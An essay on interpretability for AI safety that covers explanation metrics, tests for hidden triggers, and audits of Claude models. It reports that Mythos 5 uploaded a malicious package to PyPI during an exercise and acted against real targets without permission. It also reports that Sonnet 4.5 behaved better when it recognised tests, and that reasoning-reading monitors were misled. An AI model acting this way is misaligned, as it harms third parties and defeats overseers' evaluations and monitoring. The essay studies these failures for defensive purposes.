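The 90% rule is a better explanation than the table even though it is wrong about 100 answers. The 55% rule is worse than the table. The Alignment Research Center considers a lookup table good enough if no explanation has a lower total.

The centre suggests deciding when to stop looking by comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. It built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and adding a negated copy, so it knows that any further pattern would be accidental. Nobody has a comparable record for a trained language model, so a high total could mean either that the behaviour is complicated or that researchers have missed something.

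### The choice of code, and rare events

The bit counts depend on what else the circuit could have been. Noting that the gate is an OR takes 1 bit only because the one alternative is AND. If each gate could also have been an XOR, the same complete explanation would take about 32 bits instead of 23.

The centre's Jacob Hilton concedes that this choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that the problem is unresolved. He also wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, including some that don't correspond to precise probabilities, so the accounting remains partly informal. That informality doesn't matter much in the circuit example, because 32 bits is far below 107, but it could matter a great deal when two explanations of a neural network have similar totals.

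Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, which also adds the bits needed to state a hypothesis to the bits needed to describe what it leaves unexplained. Hilton replies that the two apply the same idea to different problems. Minimum description length selects a model for some data. Given the 256 inputs and outputs, it would select a circuit that ignores its input and always outputs TRUE. That circuit summarises the behaviour well but doesn't explain why this particular arrangement of gates produces it. The feature dictionaries described earlier come closer to an explanation because they compress a network's internal signals, but they don't directly account for the network's behaviour.

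A more serious worry for safety is that rare behaviour hardly affects the total, because the total adds up surprise over all inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves on one of a million inputs, and describing the trigger takes 50 bits. An explanation that treats misbehaviour as a random one-in-a-million event leaves only about 21 bits of surprise, so it gets a lower total than one that describes the trigger. With ten failures in ten million inputs, the same explanation would leave 214 bits, and describing the trigger would give the lower total.

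One response is to give dangerous inputs more weight. Filan raised the same problem about proofs of average accuracy, and Gross replied that the proofs already divide the inputs into cases, so changing the weights is easy, although the bounds might get much worse. Weighting helps only if someone can say which inputs or outputs are dangerous. The Alignment Research Center's more recent work assumes a detector for catastrophic outputs and tries to estimate how often it would go off.

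### Competing with random sampling

The obvious way to make such an estimate is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, which takes a very long time if they are rare. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center therefore refocused its research on the more specific goal of using knowledge of a network's structure to estimate its average output better than random samples can. *Competing with sampling* describes this goal.

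In its example, an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$. But this saving depends on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and a heuristic explanation that missed the connection would underestimate it by a factor of a trillion.

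The centre's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that using a network's structure to estimate its average output can always work at least as well as sampling. For any network architecture, there should be an estimator $G$ that takes a network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ no longer than roughly the weights. $G$ should estimate the average output at least as accurately as running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ sampled inputs would, in the same amount of time.

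The estimator must also be mechanistic. The centre has no formal definition of this, but the idea is that $G$ must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that $G$ checks. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs, because its estimate for the untested inputs would still be 0. If the network always outputs 1, the explanation has to show why.

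In this first version of the principle, an uninformative explanation can pass. Someone could write the correct average into $\pi$, and $G$ could copy it out. The centre's solution is to ask many questions at once. The network $M_\theta$ takes two inputs, a context $c$ and a random part $x$, and the estimator has to be accurate on average over contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

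If $c$ has 100 bits, a list of all the averages would be far longer than any network, so a short $\pi$ can't list them and must instead contain something from which $G$ can work them out. This is a neat way to require content because it needs no agreed list of rival functions or code for counting bits. Its weakness is that "mechanistic" is not defined, and without that requirement an estimator could just take samples.

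People probably could not read these explanations, which might be as large as the network. The centre wants an algorithm to use them instead. The talk *Low probability estimation* nevertheless presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings.

A good explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A stronger version of the principle is therefore that a second algorithm can build $\pi$ while the network trains, in about the same time as the training takes.

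### Random networks first, trained ones later

The main result so far concerns MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating such a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it. The method approximates how each layer changes the distribution of the inputs. It tracks the means, then the covariances, and then higher cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more of these makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

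For networks of fixed depth and width $n$, they prove that the method reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials and that the required error is small enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and a standard activation function, the method beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. The method gets worse as networks get deeper, although the exact dependence on depth is still a conjecture.

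These networks are unusual because their random weights contain no learned structure, so the estimator needs no explanation and can treat everything as random by default. The result is good evidence that this default can work with little compute. It provides little evidence about whether anyone can find and use the structure that training creates, which is the part that corresponds to explaining a model. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train one network to imitate another, but the imitated network had random weights.

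*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, acknowledges this gap. It suggests, as a best guess, that structure should take the form of compression, and it draws on an idea called sophistication. A random string cannot be compressed, but the sentence "it's random" contains everything important about it. Sophistication counts the bits needed to describe the pattern but not the bits that pick out one typical example of it. The Boolean circuit can be divided the same way, into the patterns that make it always output TRUE and the arbitrary choices in its top half.

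The overview also notes that nobody can specify the distribution of real users' requests in advance. The centre would learn that distribution from samples but still analyse the model mechanistically, because the model, unlike the outside world, may have been optimised by training to look good to people.

The centre doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure to improve estimates. The overview says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

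## What a narrow but reliable finding adds to a safety argument

Nobody can yet explain a large language model completely, so any safety argument based on explanations has to rely on partial ones. A partial explanation can be enough to show that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, but it is usually much less useful for showing that the model contains none.

### Presence and absence

Suppose an auditor suspects that a loan model approves anyone who enters a secret phrase. The auditor then finds a phrase that turns rejections into approvals, and a part of the network that activates on it. Ablating that part stops the phrase from working. This establishes that the model contains such a mechanism, even if the auditor doesn't understand the rest of the model.

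If the auditor tries a thousand phrases and none works, the model could still respond to another one. A correct account of how the model checks income and repayment history wouldn't rule out a secret phrase either, because a second mechanism could respond to it. For the same reason, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warned readers to consider the most malicious implementation compatible with an interpretation. To rule out a secret phrase, the auditor has to cover every phrase, or every part of the network that could respond to one.

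Tests of what a model can do differ from tests of what it will do in much the same way. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes testing what a model will do as a significantly harder scientific problem. One success shows that a model can write malware, but no number of harmless runs can show that it will never misuse an opportunity.

Some claims that a model lacks a flaw are narrow enough to prove. An auditor can test a model with two yes-or-no inputs on all four possible cases, and Gross and colleagues' proofs covered every sequence that their small transformers could receive. For large models, researchers can usually show only that a flaw is less likely.

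### A narrow test and a broad test

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an auditor can choose between two tests. The narrow test is based on a good explanation of how some flaws work. It covers 30% of the ways a flaw could arise, catches 95% of those, and gives a false alarm for 1% of sound models. The broad test catches 60% of all flaws, whatever their cause, but gives a false alarm for 20% of sound models. Among 10,000 such models, the results would be:

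| Result | Flawed models | Sound models | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow test, alarm | 285 | 90 | 76% |
| Narrow test, clean | 715 | 8,910 | 7.4% |
| Broad test, alarm | 600 | 1,800 | 25% |
| Broad test, clean | 400 | 7,200 | 5.3% |

An alarm from the narrow test is strong evidence of a flaw, while three quarters of the broad test's alarms are false. But the broad test is more reassuring when it finds nothing. Averaged over both results, the narrow test gives slightly more information about whether the model has a flaw, about 0.07 bits compared with 0.05. Over 90% of the narrow test's information comes from its alarms, which it raises for fewer than 4% of models.

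If $p$ is the chance of a flaw before the test, $c$ the share of possible flaws that the test covers, $s$ the share of those it catches, and $a$ the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1 - cs)}{p(1 - cs) + (1 - p)(1 - a)}.$$

If the narrow test were perfect within its scope, with $s = 1$ and $a = 0$, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would fall only from 7.4% to 7.2%. Doubling its coverage to 60% alone would lower that chance to 4.6%. The false alarm rate matters more when interpreting an alarm. If 5% of sound models set off the narrow test instead of 1%, an alarm would raise the chance of a flaw to only 39%. Researchers can sometimes estimate this rate by running the test on networks with random weights.

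The clean result is much better evidence for the narrower claim that the model has no flaw of the kind the test covers. The chance of such a flaw falls from 3% to less than 0.2%. Almost all of the remaining 7.4% comes from flaws outside the test's scope.

Coverage is the hardest number to obtain in practice, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a flaw could arise. If the narrow test actually covered 10% of them, a clean result would leave a 9.2% chance of a flaw, which is little reassurance. An alarm would still raise the chance to 51%. A mistake about coverage therefore does relatively little harm to a claim that a flaw is present, but it can make a claim that no flaw exists nearly worthless.

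### When several narrow tests add up

An auditor could try to make up for narrow tests by running several. This helps more when the tests miss different flaws. The table gives the chance of a flaw after one, two or three clean results, if each test has the same error rates as the narrow test.

| Clean results | All cover the same 30% | Coverage overlaps at random | Each covers a different 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
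| 1 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 4.0% | 1.6% |

Three tests that cover the same 30% of flaws add almost nothing beyond the first, which already catches nearly every flaw the others could. If a model passes all three, someone who treated the tests as independent would put the chance of a flaw at 4.0%, about half its real value. More tests also produce more false alarms. With ten independent tests, nearly 10% of sound models would fail at least one.

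Two evaluations of research sabotage show how much a safety conclusion can depend on a test's scope. In the first, UK AISI gave models research tasks and found no unprompted sabotage. The second tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. The first result is still true, but it would have been a poor basis for concluding that these models don't sabotage research.

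Tests that look different can also fail for the same reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in the model's internal signals that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

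The researchers understood very little about how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, but this narrow finding was enough to undermine the clean result. The argument that Sonnet 4.5 was safe because it had passed its tests depended on the tests working, and there was now good reason to think they didn't. The finding doesn't establish that 8% is the true rate. Nanda and colleagues note that changing a model's internal signals can have side effects, and that it is difficult to verify that the behaviour really depended on recognising the test. The subtraction also only partly removed the problem.

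### Rare behaviour and the explained fraction

A high explained fraction, such as 99% of the variance or of the loss recovered, looks like evidence of broad coverage. It is an average, though, and rare behaviour contributes little to an average. Suppose a trigger occurs in one input in a million and changes a model's score by ten standard deviations. It adds only about

$$\frac{10^2}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.01\%$$

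to the score's variance. An explanation could leave the trigger out completely and still account for 99.99% of the variance.

Bushnaq (2024) made a similar point about sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. An autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, while the model's loss rises by a small fraction of a unit.

Methods that minimise average error fit common patterns first, so rare patterns are likely to be overrepresented in the behaviour they leave unexplained. An unexplained 1% of a model's behaviour may therefore contain far more than 1% of the behaviour a safety argument is about.

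Running the model on random inputs has the same limitation. If 3,000 random inputs produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. A model that handles ten million requests a day could still fail on 10,000 of them. And someone who learns a trigger can use it in every request, even if it rarely appears in ordinary ones.

Evidence about rare behaviour has to come from methods that target it. Researchers can search for inputs that cause a dangerous output, or plant a known trigger in a model and see whether their method finds it. They can also try to estimate the probability of a dangerous output from the network's structure, as the Alignment Research Center hopes to do with heuristic explanations. A failed search is useful evidence only if the same method has found planted triggers of a similar kind.

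### Natural language autoencoders in audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal signals into text, when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the autoencoders' explanations for a conversation that ended in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian.

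The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have been enough to suggest Russian. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They also examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and the explanations mentioned the new language well before the model used it. This led them to search the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in another language.

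This example shows that a partial explanation can be useful. The researchers needed the autoencoder's text only to work out where to look. Because they could then see the faulty training data for themselves, the text could have been wrong in many details without affecting the conclusion.

The autoencoders also indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so the researchers had nothing to compare the explanations with and instead checked whether the measurements changed as expected. The explanations mentioned testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for real users' conversations, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic.

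These checks support using the autoencoders to compare one set of transcripts with another. They don't measure how often an autoencoder misses awareness that is present, so a transcript that doesn't mention testing is weak evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

Researchers know the right answer when a flaw has been planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that earlier researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with a natural language autoencoder were better at finding the root cause than agents with other tools, and could find it without seeing the training data responsible. An auditor could estimate a detection rate from experiments like this, but this one concerns a single planted flaw, and a flaw that arises by accident in training may be harder to find.

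### What Mythos 5 believed about the internet

Interpretability played a smaller part in Anthropic's 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

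Throughout the exercise, Mythos 5's written reasoning described the internet as simulated. Anthropic at first took this as evidence of what the model believed, but later decided that the model's own statements weren't enough to support such a strong claim. Its researchers then compared several kinds of evidence.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the model's reasoning during the incident | It clearly treated 1% of the evidence as a sign of the real internet |
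| Show other copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Interrupt the run and ask about real-world harm | The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% if told that the operators wouldn't read them |
| Add signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan | It said so in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often (45%) |
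| Compare internal signals with those that usually precede words such as "perhaps" | Signs of doubt appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control |
| Translate internal signals with a natural language autoencoder | For 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated (19%), the text indicated that it was real |

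The last two rows are the interpretability evidence, which Anthropic considers inconclusive on its own and only a weak sign that the model had doubts it didn't express. That seems fair, since the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often the same signal appears when a model really is in a simulation.

Anthropic also applied the autoencoders to the model's answers to follow-up questions. In 4% of the answers that called the model's actions harmless, the explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that it could continue, so the explanations may simply describe the text.

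For another model involved in the incidents, the researchers looked for the same signal in a comparison group. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack real targets but carried on with its task, and in none of the answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If the comparison group was only the 15 answers left from the same set of 225, finding none there would be unremarkable, because at a rate of 10 in 210 that would happen by chance almost half the time.

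The reruns are more convincing because they test what affected the model's actions. Stronger signs that it was on the real internet changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not its actions. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live host stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. Whatever the model believed, knowing that it might cause real harm wasn't enough to stop it. Anthropic, however, places more trust in the written reasoning and the follow-up answers, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

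### What the audits and searches had missed

Anthropic's researchers found no sign of misalignment this severe in their audit before release. They had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. They have since added one. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

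The search for further incidents shows how much work it can take to support a claim that there are no others. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

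Finding all four known incidents is a useful check on the search. But a method that catches just under half of all incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The researchers also knew about these four when they designed the search, so it may have worked better on them than it would on an unfamiliar kind of incident.

Anthropic also tested which monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Monitors that read the model's reasoning caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three. Using both is better than using several monitors that all rely on the model's reasoning, since one misleading argument could defeat all of those.

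A separate incident occurred during an exercise in which UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, models acted against real people or organisations without permission, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that UK AISI recorded. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

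Newer models behaved better when researchers tested them afterwards. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement. Either could explain a lower rate of attacks, so the lower rate would support a safety argument only if it also held when the models weren't aware of a test. A reliable measure of that awareness would therefore be valuable even if it explained nothing else about the models.

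### What to record in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and gives the evidence for each. A narrow finding can be very useful in such an argument if the people writing it keep track of what the finding doesn't cover. They should record this for each finding, along with the claim, its scope and the error rate.

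| What to record | Clean result on the invented narrow test | Language switching in Opus 4.6 | Unspoken doubts in Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model has no flaw of the kinds tested | Faulty training data contributed to the switches | The model represented the internet as real while calling it simulated |
| Scope | 30% of the ways a flaw could arise | Early versions of the model, five conversations | 234 actions in one transcript |
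| Error rate | Misses 5% of flaws within its scope, with 1% false alarms | No rate, but researchers found the faulty data | Unknown for the autoencoder |
| Remainder | A 7.3% chance of some other flaw | Any other causes of switching | Whether the doubts affected any action |

The rest of the safety argument has to address the kinds of flaw the test doesn't cover. After a clean result, testing again for the same kinds would be a waste of effort. The developer would do better to test for other kinds, or to argue that the model couldn't do serious harm even with a flaw, because monitors would catch it or because the model has no access to anything important.

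A developer can also restrict the model's use to the scope of the evidence. If the tests cover only a model without internet access, the developer can deploy it that way. But the argument then depends on that restriction as well as on the tests. In Anthropic's four incidents, the model's instructions included such a restriction and the evaluators expected it, but it wasn't in place.

The scope should also include the model version. Further training can change the mechanism a finding describes, so the developer has to repeat the test on the new version or explain why the result still applies.

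### The pragmatic case for narrow findings

Researchers disagree about whether to collect more narrow findings or to aim for complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda and colleagues, announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal because it was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress with proxy tasks, which use current models to stand in for problems expected with future ones. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

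Their experience with sparse autoencoders was an important reason. They spent much of 2024 on these, and found versions with lower error for the same number of active features. But they couldn't say what the remaining error meant, or how low it needed to be. They learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, they expected classifiers built on an autoencoder's features to work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false.

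Nanda and colleagues judge a narrow finding by what people can do with it, and the Sonnet 4.5 case showed that even a very incomplete understanding can be enough to be useful. They also recognise that proxy tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model openly plans to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda recommended a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence, including simple probes. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarises Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". A portfolio is a sensible response to narrow methods, but the invented tests show that its value depends on the methods missing different flaws. Researchers need to measure this, for example by checking which planted flaws each method misses.

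Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That work includes detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

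A model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, even an unreliable view of a model's internal signals will become more valuable.

### The case for complete explanations

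Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still defends full reverse-engineering as a personal view, emphasizing its use for debugging models. In a 2024 reply to Bushnaq, Gao proposed judging sparse autoencoders partly by whether researchers can give necessary and sufficient conditions for each feature to activate. This demanding standard is the right one for claims of absence. A sufficient condition identifies some of the inputs that activate a feature, but it must also be necessary for researchers to conclude that the feature stays inactive on all others.

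In *Returning to ARC*, the Alignment Research Center's executive director describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks' behaviour and use them to detect misalignment, and calls it an ambitious attempt to address the core difficulties directly. A narrow finding is most useful to this programme if the method behind it can eventually cover a whole network.

If Cammarata's 2026 argument that individual neurons are already understandable is correct, such coverage becomes more realistic, because researchers could describe neurons one at a time with some hope of finishing. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive paid particular attention to the argument during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

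Most of the replies to Cammarata are about coverage. Many descriptions of single neurons could be accurate even if Hilton is right about how little researchers understand and inneratom-ai is right about how many neurons each token needs. But their points suggest that these descriptions, even given Goodfire's strong scores for individual ones, are a long way from supporting the claim that a model contains nothing dangerous.

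Nanda and colleagues agree that ambitious work might succeed with more time, and describe it as "one bet among several". They think it faces serious obstacles, including self-repair, the kind of compensation that the backup heads provide in GPT-2 small. Self-repair is a particular problem for absence claims, because a part may have been doing something even if ablating it changes nothing.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objects that choosing research for its foreseeable benefits steers people away from important discoveries, since even Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how theirs would be used. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce risk substantially even if they never solve the whole problem.

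### Doubts about both programmes

Some critics doubt that either approach is worth the effort. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that results such as induction heads and pixel attributions have had little practical use. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from 2023, one participant finds no plausible account of how the field would solve core problems such as auditing a model for deception, but still considers it a reasonable bet for some resources. Work on natural language autoencoders has since partly answered these doubts by helping auditors find causes of bad behaviour, though it hasn't shown that a model is free of deception.

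*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pragmatic work gets the worst of both approaches, because researchers do the extra work of examining a model's internals but then have to compete with simpler methods that don't require it. Work then survives if it improves a score, whether or not it produces understanding. The paper cites natural language autoencoders as an example of a tool that fails in two ways, because nobody can trace which part of an internal signal led to a given explanation, and the text may describe thoughts the model never had.

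That objection is strong if someone uses the autoencoder as a monitor and acts directly on its text. It is much weaker for cases like the language switching, where the researchers used the text only to form a hypothesis and then confirmed it from the training data.

Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks. The invented narrow test shows how large the error can be. An auditor who forgot that the test's 95% detection rate applies only to flaws within its scope would conclude from a clean result that the chance of a flaw was 0.6%. The real chance would be 7.4%, about 13 times as high.
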